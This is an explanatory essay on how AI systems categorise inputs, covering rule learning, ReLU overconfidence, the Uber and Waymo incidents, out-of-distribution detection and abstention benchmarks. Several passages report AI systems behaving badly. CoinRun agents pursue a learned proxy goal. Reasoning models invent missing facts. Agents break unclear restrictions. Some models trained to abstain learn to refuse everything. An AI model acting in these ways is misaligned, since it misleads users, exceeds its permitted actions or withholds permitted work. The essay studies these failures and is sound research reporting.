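The result depended on model size. A language model with 70 billion parameters partly followed rules even when the examples were in context, while one with a billion relied almost entirely on similarity. Chan and colleagues suspected that large models learn to follow rules from language, which is full of them. In support, they found that small transformers also followed rules in context after training on problems that required it. The result for weights may not be general either, since Dasgupta and colleagues had found that standard neural networks rely on similarity to their training examples.

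Later experiments confirm that language models can infer rules from examples in a prompt. Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, gave models sets of objects such as "medium blue rectangle" and asked which were "wudsy", a made-up word whose meaning they had to work out from feedback. It might mean "blue or small, but not both". The models matched the pattern of human answers at least as well as the best earlier simulations, which had logical operators such as "and" and "not" built in. The models also seemed to infer different rules than those simulations did, so they probably weren't just using the same logic.

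Rule-like answers don't prove that a model has stored a rule. *Abstraction via exemplars?* (2023) examined how BERT, an early language model, learned the grammatical category of new words. The new words' embeddings moved towards those of known members of the category, and this closeness was enough to make BERT appear to apply an abstract rule.

The more recent *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) puts definitions and a misleading example in the same prompt. The prompt defines word endings for an invented language, such as "-or" for big, "-um" for one and "-nak" for many. It shows that one big zud is "zud-or-um" and asks for the word for many big wugs. The definitions give "wug-or-nak", while copying the closest example gives "wug-or-um". Of 17 open models, six strongly favoured the copied answer, eight strongly favoured the correct one, and three were in between.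 Size didn't explain the split, since a 12-billion-parameter model copied while a 1.7-billion-parameter model applied the definitions.

Training seems to matter more. When Yang and colleagues trained a model further on ordinary passages that define a term and later use it, the model kept copying examples. Its behaviour did change when they trained it on documents that defined endings and then asked questions about them. Adding a few examples to a written definition may therefore backfire with some models, because they may copy the closest example even where the definition calls for a different answer. The 17 models tested did not include the leading closed models, which may well do better.

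Whether new information is better put in the prompt or in the weights depends on the task. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) taught Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model, facts about fictional people and invented categories. After further training on statements that gave a person's name and then a description, the model almost never produced the name when given the description. With the same statements in its prompt, it was nearly always right. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) used artificial languages and found that further training worked better than prompting on strings like those in the training data. The two methods did equally well on less familiar strings, but learning from the prompt was more sensitive to which symbols the language used.

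Both methods did poorly in one test by Lampinen and colleagues. The model learned only that a new category belonged to a larger one, for example that "gruds" are a kind of "abme", and had to infer that whatever is true of abmes is true of gruds. This inference has the same form as the easy last step in applying the park rule, but this model had difficulty with it even when the relevant facts were in its prompt.

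### Do models and people sort things the same way?

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) tested how closely language models' categories match human ones. They collected 1,049 items in 34 categories from psychologists' studies of typicality in the 1970s, including Rosch's. They then took embeddings of the items from more than 40 language models, grouped them with a clustering program, and compared the groups with the human categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models averaged about 0.55 at their best layer. BERT's large version scored 0.60, which matched or exceeded the scores of models a hundred times its size.

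Agreement was much weaker within categories. Shani and colleagues measured how close each item's embedding was to the embedding of its category's name, such as "robin" to "bird", and compared this with people's ratings of how typical the item was. For most models the correlation was below 0.2. The layers that separated categories best reflected typicality less well than the models' input layer did.

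This may be partly because the distance between two words is a crude measure of typicality. Xu and colleagues used embeddings of descriptions to predict how people rate things on particular scales, such as animals by speed, and got a median correlation of 0.82 over 52 scales. The result suggests that models hold a lot of graded information about category members, although speed is not the same as typicality. The predictions were least accurate for judgements that people based on colour or texture, which are hard to learn from text.

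Shani and colleagues couldn't include closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude, whose embeddings aren't available to outsiders. Other researchers have asked models questions instead. In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) asked 77 open models which of two objects was more similar to a third, 35,000 times each, and compared the results with judgements from 12,340 people. Models with extra training in following instructions agreed better with people. Agreement was also higher for typical members of a category than for unusual ones, which is discouraging for anyone using a model on novel inputs. Greater ability doesn't guarantee closer agreement. The researchers also tested GPT-5.4, and some open models that scored much lower on reasoning tests agreed with people more closely than it did.

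The newest models seem to favour the most typical members of a category more than people do. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models, including GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, to name one member of each of 96 categories. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers for trees and "hammer" 95% of those for tools. People's answers were more varied in 18 of the 20 categories with human data. *Comparing Semantic Navigation in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) similarly found that when Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o listed several members of a category, their answers stayed closer to its centre than people's did.

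This is consistent with the weak typicality correlations, because a model can pick the same best example as people and still rank the rest differently. It also doesn't show that models misclassify unusual members, since a model that always names the oak may still recognise a monkey puzzle as a tree. In *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025), which used narrow Italian categories, the models' lists had no significant overlap with people's, but they included valid members that nobody had thought of.

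Models and people can also differ in which cases they find hard. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) asked vision models and people to pick the odd one out of three images, then compared the models' uncertainty with people's response times. The two measures were moderately correlated (0.21 to 0.43) when the task was to find the boundary between categories, but almost unrelated when the images came from broadly different categories or all from the same one. Training the models further to match human judgements more closely raised the correlation for broad categories to about 0.5. Without such training, a system that refers its least certain cases to a person may itself decide many cases that people would find difficult.

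## What goes wrong when an input fits none of the trained categories?

Suppose a classifier has to label a delivery robot as a car, a bicycle or a pedestrian. In many networks, the probability given to a label can go up as the input gets less like anything in the training data, so a high probability doesn't show that the robot fits the category well.

### More distance, more confidence

The classifier in the earlier example gave a photograph scores of 2 for car, 1 for bicycle and 0 for pedestrian. Suppose each score is a weighted sum of the features, with no added constant (or "bias term"). Then if every feature becomes five times as strong, every score becomes five times as large.

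| Strength of the features | Scores | Probability of "car" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2, 1, 0 | 67% |
| Twice as strong | 4, 2, 0 | 87% |
| Five times as strong | 10, 5, 0 | 99% |

The strongest version has the same features in the same proportions as the original, so it is no more like a car, just further from the photographs the classifier learned from. But softmax depends on the gaps between the scores, which have grown from 1 to 5, so the classifier's confidence rises. The exemplar model's confidence at least stayed at 84% when the new item moved far away.

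Real networks aren't this simple, but a very common type ends up doing the same thing. These networks are built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero if it isn't. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that for almost any input x, multiplying x by a larger and larger factor α brings such a network's confidence in some category k, written P(k | αx), arbitrarily close to 100%.

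The proof uses the fact that each ReLU unit is either on or off. As long as none of them switches, the whole network works like a linear classifier with one fixed set of weights and constants. There are finitely many on-off combinations, and each covers a region of possible inputs. These regions are convex, so a straight path that leaves one can't come back to it. An input that keeps growing in one direction therefore eventually stays in a single region. After that, every score changes at a steady rate, the gap between the top score and the rest keeps widening, and the constants matter less and less. The only condition is that no two categories have identical weights within a region, and Hein and colleagues found it hard to imagine a normally trained network that violated it.

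Making the network bigger doesn't help, because the proof holds for any number of units. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common way to lower a classifier's confidence, doesn't help either. In the example above, dividing by five brings the 99% back down to 67%, but an input 25 times as strong as the original then gets 99% again. A rule that stops the classifier from answering when its confidence is low also fails, because its confidence on these inputs is high.

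Radial basis function networks, the type related to Kruschke's ALCOVE, don't have this fault. Each category's score is a weighted sum of the input's similarities to stored points. When an input is far from all of those points, the similarities shrink to almost nothing, so every score is close to 0 and softmax gives each of three categories about 33%.

The theorem shows that nothing in the design of a ReLU network makes confidence fall as inputs get stranger. It doesn't directly apply to photographs, because pixel brightness is limited, or to transformers, because their attention layers don't divide into linear regions in this way. So it doesn't prove that a network will be 99% sure a delivery robot is a car. Hein and colleagues also point to earlier reports of confident errors on pictures designed to fool a network and in a medical diagnosis task. When they trained networks to spread probability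 evenly across the categories for images of random noise, the networks also became less confident about unrelated pictures.

### The crash in Tempe

An extra label for unknown objects helps with forced choice only if the system then responds sensibly to those objects. The software in Uber's test cars had such a label, "other". On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of these cars hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, includes a timeline from the car's records.

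The car detected objects with a laser scanner, radar and cameras, and the software classified each one as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It predicted where an object would go from the object's earlier positions and a goal that depended on its category. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, for instance, the goal was normally to continue along that lane. An "other" object had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. Whenever an object's category changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions.

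| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Stationary and along the left lane, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
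| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The woman was crossing the road the whole time, but whenever the software changed her label, it treated her as a new object with no tracking history. When a label lasted long enough for the software to predict movement, it predicted that she would travel along the next lane with the traffic, as a car or a cyclist would. It never labelled her a pedestrian. The NTSB attributed this to her being away from a crosswalk, because the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". Even the right label might not have been enough, because the software also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, although it could sometimes predict a crossing from their speed if it kept labelling them as pedestrians.

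The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the collision. Uber had programmed it to wait one second at that point because the company was worried about false alarms. Uber had also programmed it not to brake hard if hard braking could no longer prevent a collision. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles an hour.

Classification was only part of what went wrong. The NTSB said the probable cause was that the human operator had been looking at her phone and failed to watch the road. It also criticised Uber's safety culture. Uber's software had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while the software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements, assuming perfect sensors. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below ten miles an hour in the other three.

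Still, Uber's design made an uncertain label far more dangerous than it had to be. The object had been moving towards the car's lane for several seconds, and detecting that movement didn't require knowing whether it was a bicycle or a pedestrian. Uber later changed the software so that it kept an object's history after relabelling it.

### Right label, wrong response

The more recent cases in US safety documents involve Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, and mostly went wrong at a later stage. In Atlanta on 22 September 2025, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, then drove around the front of the bus near children who were getting off. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, gives this account in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the document it used to open an investigation. Topka, director of NHTSA's Office of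 Defects Investigation, also asked Waymo about a letter listing 19 documented incidents in Austin.

Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars were already yielding to the buses. But Waymo had also programmed them not to impede priority vehicles, including school buses, and an update in August had changed how the software predicted what other road users would do next. As a result, the software could determine that a waiting car might be impeding the bus, and drive it on to get out of the way.

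So the software identified the bus correctly but responded to it wrongly. It then miscategorized waiting for the bus as impeding it, though the designers can't have meant that to include a car waiting for a bus with its stop arm out. Waymo responded by preventing the rule about impeding from overriding the duty to stay stopped. This account comes from Waymo, which said it knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

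In Austin on 12 January 2026, after Waymo had installed the remedy, a person gave one of its cars the wrong label for a school bus. According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. Referring doubtful cases to a person is a standard precaution, but here the car was safely stopped until the person answered.

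Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the school bus incidents the regulator identified took place after Waymo finished installing the software fix in November 2025. The regulator opened a new inquiry in November 2026 to find out why. Until it reports, it is unclear how many of those cars misread the bus and how many read it correctly but responded wrongly. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes Waymo's reply that it had improved the cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March.

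Waymo also recalled its cars over how they handled flooded roads. On 20 April 2026, an empty car on a road with a 40-mile-an-hour limit detected water that might be too deep to drive through, and it slowed down but kept going. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the defect as slowing without stopping, so the software had detected the danger but responded too weakly.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which concerns roadworks on freeways, describes both kinds of fault. In Phoenix in April, Waymo cars failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into construction zones. In the San Francisco Bay Area in May, seven cars drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo said the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Its remedy included making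 a car slow down when the software detects that it may be in a construction zone. This handles an uncertain label better than Uber's software did, because the car can respond before the classification is certain.

### Learning the wrong feature

Sometimes a system appears to have learned a category but has actually learned a feature that accompanied it in the training examples. Researchers call this shortcut learning. In the earlier park example, only the blue object with a motor showed that the ban was on motors and not on red things. Without that object, the training examples would not favor motors, the feature the developers had in mind, over redness.

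The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past enemies to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained agents (programs that learn by trial and error which actions earn a reward) on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents tended to run past it to the end of the level. They seemed to have learned to go right, which had always led to the coin in training.

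A success rate alone can hide this. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent with the standard training got the coin in 59% of levels, but a program that only moved or jumped to the right, at random, got it in 55.5%, because the coin is often on the way. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

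Langosco and colleagues had made a stricter comparison. They worked out how often an agent would pick up an invisible coin, which it could only do by accident. Their agents missed the real coin less often than they would have missed an invisible one, even when the coin had always been at the end in training. So the coin probably had some influence on those agents' behavior, though much less than the direction.

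The more often Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random during training, the less often the agents ran past it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeats the experiment and reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level later coped with coins anywhere. A little variation was apparently enough for the agent to distinguish the coin from the end of the level. But someone first has to realise that the two could be confused. That is easy in a game with one coin and one wall, and much harder for "pedestrian" or "damage in transit", where any number of features might have coincided with the category by chance.

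### When the usual features come apart

The designers of the CoinRun experiment knew they wanted the agent to get the coin. In other cases, designers have never had to choose between two features because the two have always appeared together. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, calls the resulting problem "model splintering", in which a category that works well in one model of the world becomes badly underdefined when the world changes or the model gets more detailed.

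*"Generalised" models*, a set of slides by Armstrong, includes the example of a Croatian, communist, Yugoslav nationalist in the 1980s. Such a person could have strong political preferences and no reason to ask whether Croatia or Yugoslavia came first. When Croatia declared independence in 1991, the question became unavoidable, and their old preferences might not answer it.

Armstrong's other example is a furry red egg that contains vanadium and doesn't glow in the dark. It comes from a thought experiment by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky about a factory that sorts two kinds of objects. One kind is blue, furry and egg-shaped, glows in the dark and contains vanadium. The other is red, smooth and cube-shaped, doesn't glow and contains palladium. As long as these features stay together, a worker can sort by any of them. Armstrong's egg has the shape, fur and metal of the first kind but the colour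 and lack of glow of the second. If the purpose of the sorting is to collect vanadium, the egg belongs with the first kind, but a program that learned only from sorted objects may have no way to infer that purpose.

A category can also splinter without any new object appearing. Armstrong gives an example from the history of physics, where scientists first described a gas by general laws and later as many bouncing atoms. A single temperature corresponds to an enormous number of arrangements of atoms, and it is not obvious what the temperature of three atoms would be. An AI system that keeps learning could similarly adopt a more detailed description of the world, in which an instruction that used to be clear has several possible meanings.

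Much of this is Waismann's idea of open texture in a new setting, and Armstrong could just as well have used "mother", which medical technology divided into three roles, as his example instead of the egg. He adds a concern with systems that have to act on such categories. His examples are illustrations, so they can't show how often splintering occurs. Waymo's encounters with school buses seem to be a real case, though. In ordinary traffic, a car can yield to a bus by keeping out of its way. At a school stop, the car has to stay where it is, so yielding and keeping out of the way, which usually go together, conflict.

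More training examples can fix shortcut learning, but they won't necessarily fix splintering. If people have never decided which feature matters, their past labels can't reflect a decision, and even a larger model can't learn one from them. A larger model might detect the conflict sooner and ask for clarification.

### Mistakes on easy questions

Current models also make mistakes, irregularly, about ordinary things. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy, in families of four related questions. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. The exam is useful evidence about how well a correct answer on one input predicts a correct answer on the next, though it isn't a test of novel inputs.

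The five best models got 96% to 98% of the answers right on a single try. When they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and related questions, they averaged 85.8%. Scattered mistakes would produce roughly this drop. If each answer has a 97% chance of being right, the chance of getting four right in a row is 0.97⁴, or about 89%. The five models also succeeded at least once in every family, so their mistakes don't seem to come from a few impossible kinds of question that a developer could exclude.

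This unreliability is much less severe in stronger models. Among 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, the consistent score ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%, but every model could succeed at least once in 98.5% or more of the families. So the weaker models could do almost all of the tasks, but not reliably. The 12 include cheaper, faster models as well as the companies' best, and they differ in training as well as size, so size alone may not explain the differences in score.

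Trick questions in text have also become less of a problem. For a long time, ordinary people outscored every model on SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 such questions about everyday situations. Claude Fable scored 81.9%, close to the human baseline of 83.7%, which comes from only nine people. The SimpleBench team has since crossed out its claim that people outperform every model.

Progress has been slower with pictures. In the exam by Kelly and colleagues, errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the remaining wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped far less with pictures than with text. A system that overlooks a delivery robot's motor can misclassify the robot even if it reasons correctly from the definition of "vehicle".

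## Can a system recognise that an input is new to it?

A classifier that has to call a delivery robot a car, a bicycle or a pedestrian would be less dangerous if another program warned that the robot was unlike anything in the training data. Researchers call this task out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, because the input comes from a different distribution from the training data. Most of these programs score each input and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

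### Scoring how unusual an input is

The simplest score is the highest probability that the classifier gives to any label, known as the maximum softmax probability:

MSP(x) = the largest P(label | x)

Low confidence in a network's output is supposed to indicate a new input. Networks can be very confident about strange inputs, but this measure still competes well with more elaborate scores, according to Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*.

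The energy score uses information that softmax discards:

E(x) = −log(sum of exp(score) for all labels)

Lower energy means a more familiar input. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give the same probabilities as scores of −8, −9 and −10, but the energy is −2.4 in the first case and 7.6 in the second. The energy score can therefore distinguish an input that fits a label fairly well from one that fits none. However, a ReLU network can still give an unfamiliar input low energy. If an input's features become five times as strong and the scores rise from 2, 1 and 0 to 10, 5 and 0, the energy falls from −2.4 to −10.0, as if the input had become more familiar.

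A third method ignores the scores and measures how far the input's features are from the average of the nearest category. The usual measure is the squared Mahalanobis distance:

D(x) = the smallest value, over all categories c, of (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)

Here e(x) is the input's list of features, μ_c is the average for category c, and Σ describes how much the features vary within categories and how they vary together. With one feature, D is the square of the number of standard deviations between the input and the average. If cars average 10 on some feature with a standard deviation of 2, an object at 16 is three standard deviations away, so D is 9. A nearest-centroid classifier also computes such distances but doesn't output them.

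In 2013 Walter Scheirer and colleagues built the problem into the classifier itself. In what they called open-set recognition, a classifier has to sort the known categories and also reject everything else. They described the region far from all the training examples as open space, and defined the risk of claiming too much of it:

open-space risk = (volume of open space labelled as the category) ÷ (total volume labelled as the category)

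A classifier that labels everything on one side of a line as a car includes unlimited open space in that category, so its open space risk is close to 1. A classifier that accepts only objects close to a known car has a risk near 0. But a classifier could also reach 0 by accepting only exact copies of its training examples, so Scheirer and colleagues minimised this risk together with the errors on known categories.

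### Near and far

A far novelty is an input from another domain, such as a handwritten digit shown to a classifier of animals and vehicles. A near novelty is a new kind of thing within the same domain, such as a kind of animal the classifier wasn't trained on. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a standard test collection, compares nearly 40 detection methods on ImageNet photographs. *GROOD* (2023) lists which image sets it treats as near and which as far.

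The usual measure is the AUROC, which is the probability that a detector rates a random familiar input as more familiar than a random new one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. When Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537. The network had learned the features that separate cats from airplanes and trucks, and dogs presumably share most of those features.

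Inputs that differ greatly from the training data are usually easier to recognise as new, but not always. In the OpenOOD collection, close-up photographs of textures count as far from ImageNet, yet Li and colleagues found that softmax and energy scores did little better than guessing on the striped ones. They also tested 14 ImageNet models with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images. On average, detectors using scores of this type also accepted more than 60% of the new images.

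Larger models trained on more varied data are better at detecting new inputs. To find out how much better detectors could get, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle" on labelled examples of both familiar and new images, which a real detector never has. With features from DINOv2, a very large vision model, the oracle's AUROC was still a little under 0.95 on a hard set of new images that resembled the familiar ones, and the real detectors scored lower. General models can also do poorly on specialised images. *ICONIC-444* (2026), which tests novelty detection on industrial photographs, found that CLIP was poor at both naming the known objects and detecting new ones.

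### Unusual features don't make a new category

Li and colleagues argue that better scores won't fix this, because the methods measure something other than whether an input belongs to a new category. A distance score measures whether the input's features are unusual, and a softmax score measures whether the classifier is unsure which of its labels to choose.

A classifier may be unsure about a photograph of a desk even if it was trained on thousands of desks, because the photograph could reasonably be labelled "keyboard" or "mouse". When Li and colleagues compared ImageNet photographs that fit several labels with photographs of new categories, the AUROC for telling the two apart was only about 0.6. Conversely, a classifier trained only on cars and trucks may be confident that a dog is a truck.

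One remedy is to add an "other" label and train the network on examples of it. Li and colleagues trained a network on images of keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "other". It rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but had trouble rejecting hamsters and mice. Another remedy is to train the network to give low-confidence predictions for a large set of unrelated images. This helped on most tests with new categories but lowered accuracy by more than 10% on altered versions of familiar images.

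Estimating how probable each input is doesn't reliably identify new ones, even when the estimates are perfect. Li and colleagues give a simple example in which familiar inputs follow a bell curve around 0 and new ones follow a bell curve around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar inputs gives 2 and −2 the same low probability, although an input at 2 is far more likely to be new. Its AUROC is about 0.86. A badly wrong model that places the familiar inputs far to the left gives an input a lower probability the further right it lies, and has an AUROC of 0.92.

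Detection can still be useful despite these examples. Li and colleagues accept that training on many categories generally improves it, and a network that has only ever seen airplanes, cats and trucks is an extreme case. The oracle's score of nearly 0.95 also suggests that large models already contain most of the information a detector needs, even if nobody knows in advance which features to use. A warning that the classifier is uncertain between two labels is useful whether or not the input is new. Confident mistakes are a more serious problem because they produce no such warning.

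A system should sometimes ignore a change in its inputs. A new hospital scanner, for example, may change how every image looks without changing any diagnosis, and doctors would rather have a model that still works on the new images than one that rejects them all.

### What mathematics can guarantee

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) extended their 2022 paper on whether an algorithm trained only on familiar examples could learn to detect new inputs. They count detection as learnable if, with enough examples, the algorithm's error gets arbitrarily close to the lowest achievable, whatever familiar and new inputs it meets from a given range of possibilities.

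Fang and colleagues proved that detecting inputs from unknown categories is not learnable in general. One reason is that the same input could sometimes come from either a known or an unknown category. The best decision then depends on how common unknown categories are, and the training examples contain no information about that. Even without this overlap, standard fully connected networks can learn detection only if the number of possible inputs is finite. The researchers also proved that detection is learnable in some settings, including one where unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style. They recommend designing different detectors for different situations rather than expecting one to work everywhere.

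Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more optimistic. They confirm that a lack of overlap between familiar and new inputs is not enough to make detection learnable, but show that a known minimum gap between them is. The algorithm accepts an input as familiar only if it is within that gap of a training example. New inputs are never that close, so the algorithm rejects them all, and it rejects fewer familiar inputs as the examples accumulate. They suggest that detectors may work in practice because real data often have properties like this.

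Such a gap is not guaranteed for delivery robots, though. There may be no gap at all for Fuller's memorial truck, because the truck's own features are the same as any other truck's.

Conformal prediction gives a set of labels that is guaranteed to contain the right one with a chosen probability, say 90%. Its users set aside some labelled examples and score how badly the correct label fits each one. With 99 examples, they take the 90th smallest score as the limit. For a new input, the set includes every label whose score is within that limit.

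The guarantee holds even if the classifier is bad, although a bad classifier needs larger sets. But it requires the new input and the set-aside examples to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable. A delivery robot breaks this condition. If the only labels are "car", "bicycle" and "pedestrian", no set can contain the right answer, so coverage for robots is 0%. If robots make up a fifth of the traffic and coverage for everything else is exactly 90%, overall coverage drops to 72%.

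The method can instead be used to limit false alarms. The system raises an alarm only when an input is stranger than almost all of the set-aside examples, which keeps the average false-alarm rate on familiar inputs below a chosen level. This still requires the familiar inputs to be exchangeable with the examples, and it doesn't guarantee how many new inputs the system will catch.

### The cost of false alarms

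New inputs are usually rare, so even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a detector catches 95% of new inputs and wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones. Across 100,000 inputs, the share of its alarms that are false depends heavily on how many of the inputs are new.

| Share of inputs that are new | New inputs caught | False alarms | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 95 | 4,995 | 1.9% |
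| 1 in 100 | 950 | 4,950 | 16% |
| 1 in 10 | 9,500 | 4,500 | 68% |

In the first row, a person who spent one minute on each alarm would need about 85 hours to find 95 new inputs, and would probably stop checking carefully long before finishing. The row also assumes an optimistic detection rate. A detector that missed 60% of new inputs, roughly as the softmax and energy scores did on ImageNet, would catch only 40 of them with the same number of false alarms.

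A system can tolerate many false alarms if its response to each causes little disruption. Slowing down slightly, as in Waymo's remedy for construction zones, only delays a car briefly, while emergency braking in traffic is itself dangerous.

### Do language models decline when they should?

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on a mix of ordinary questions and more than 35,000 that have no definite answer. Some of these lacked necessary information, such as how much of a drug to give a dog when the dose is per kilogram and the dog's weight isn't given. Others rested on a false premise, asked about matters of opinion or had no known answer.

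When a customer leaves out how the screen cracked, a refund chatbot must decide whether to answer or decline. Models face a similar choice with unanswerable questions, though these aren't the same as novel inputs. In tests on unanswerable questions, models including GPT-4o and o1 often answered when they should have declined. Increasing a model's size had almost no effect, but telling it in its instructions when to decline helped.

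Training models to reason made the problem worse. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from, and found that the reasoning models declined to answer 24% less often on average, even in mathematics and science. Their written reasoning often contained doubts, but they still invented the missing information and gave a definite answer.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, found that leading models still declined only 18.6% to 41.4% of questions with missing information, although they did well on the solvable ones. Further training on such questions raised the rate for one Qwen model from 21.1% to 63.6%. But that model detected that something was missing in 77.8% of cases, so it sometimes answered even when it had detected the gap. Gu and colleagues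 then trained models to write down whether a question was answerable before trying to solve it, and to stop if it wasn't. These models almost always declined once they had detected the gap.

*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared 83 people with seven reasoning models. The people were better than every model at recognising unanswerable questions, and spent about as long on them as on answerable ones. The comparison somewhat favours people, because they chose between "answerable" and "not definitively answerable", while the models wrote free answers after a warning that information might be missing. Versions of the models without reasoning training were better at declining than at answering, which supports the view that reasoning training causes the reasoning models' weakness at this. The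 models were open and had at most 32 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to the strongest ones.

The likely cause is that ordinary training gives no reward for declining to answer. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, consider a model that receives a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and c for declining. If the model has a probability p of being right, its average reward for guessing is p, so declining is better only when p is less than c. In ordinary training c is 0, so guessing is never worse than declining.

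Setting c above 0 seems to solve this, but in practice the model may learn to decline everything. In a maze task where a program could either look for the goal or retreat to a safe square, every value of c from 0.3 up soon produced a program that always retreated. Once a program almost never tries the hard task, it gets almost no evidence that trying could pay. Arora and colleagues therefore trained models to maximise

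(1 − c) × log(probability of success) + c × log(1 − probability of error)

The first term falls without limit as the probability of success approaches zero, so a model that always gives up scores very poorly. On AIME, a mathematics competition, the most cautious setting reduced wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9%, while correct answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points.

That is an impressive trade, but the AIME problems all had answers, and the model declined because they were too hard for it. A model can learn to recognise questions it is likely to get wrong without learning to recognise questions nobody could answer. *EARS* (2026) also raises the concern that the artificially altered questions used to test for this may differ from the incomplete requests real users make. Open-texture cases, such as whether a delivery robot is a vehicle, are different again because no fact is missing.

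### Asking the right question

Declining to answer leaves the user's problem unsolved, so asking for the missing information is often better. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trains a small model to refuse to guess, then follow the refusal with a question or a description of what is missing.

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five gaps in the information the agent needs. The agent can ask a simulated colleague questions, and if it leaves even one gap unfilled, it will almost certainly fail the task. Many of the gaps are about categories. In one task, the agent has to count the "quick pit stops" in a database of motor races, but nothing defines how quick a stop has to be.

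| Model, database tasks | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |

On the programming tasks, every model solved fewer than 10% when it had to ask questions. Stronger models have come out since, but Trinh and colleagues also showed that the skill of asking can improve separately. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model to ask better questions, and it solved more tasks.

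A later study, *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), suggests that agents can also finish a task without noticing that they have done it in a forbidden way. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, on 48 tasks, leaving out or blurring different parts of the instructions. When the goal was unclear, the share of tasks completed fell by 57.2 percentage points. When the restrictions were unclear, agents completed almost as many tasks as before, but the share of runs that obeyed the restrictions fell by 73 percentage points. The second figure is partly unfair to the agents, because some of them had never received the restriction they broke. Still, an agent that doesn't know which files it may open could ask. The researchers estimated that answering the questions agents did ask would help them finish some of the incomplete tasks but prevent few of the violations.

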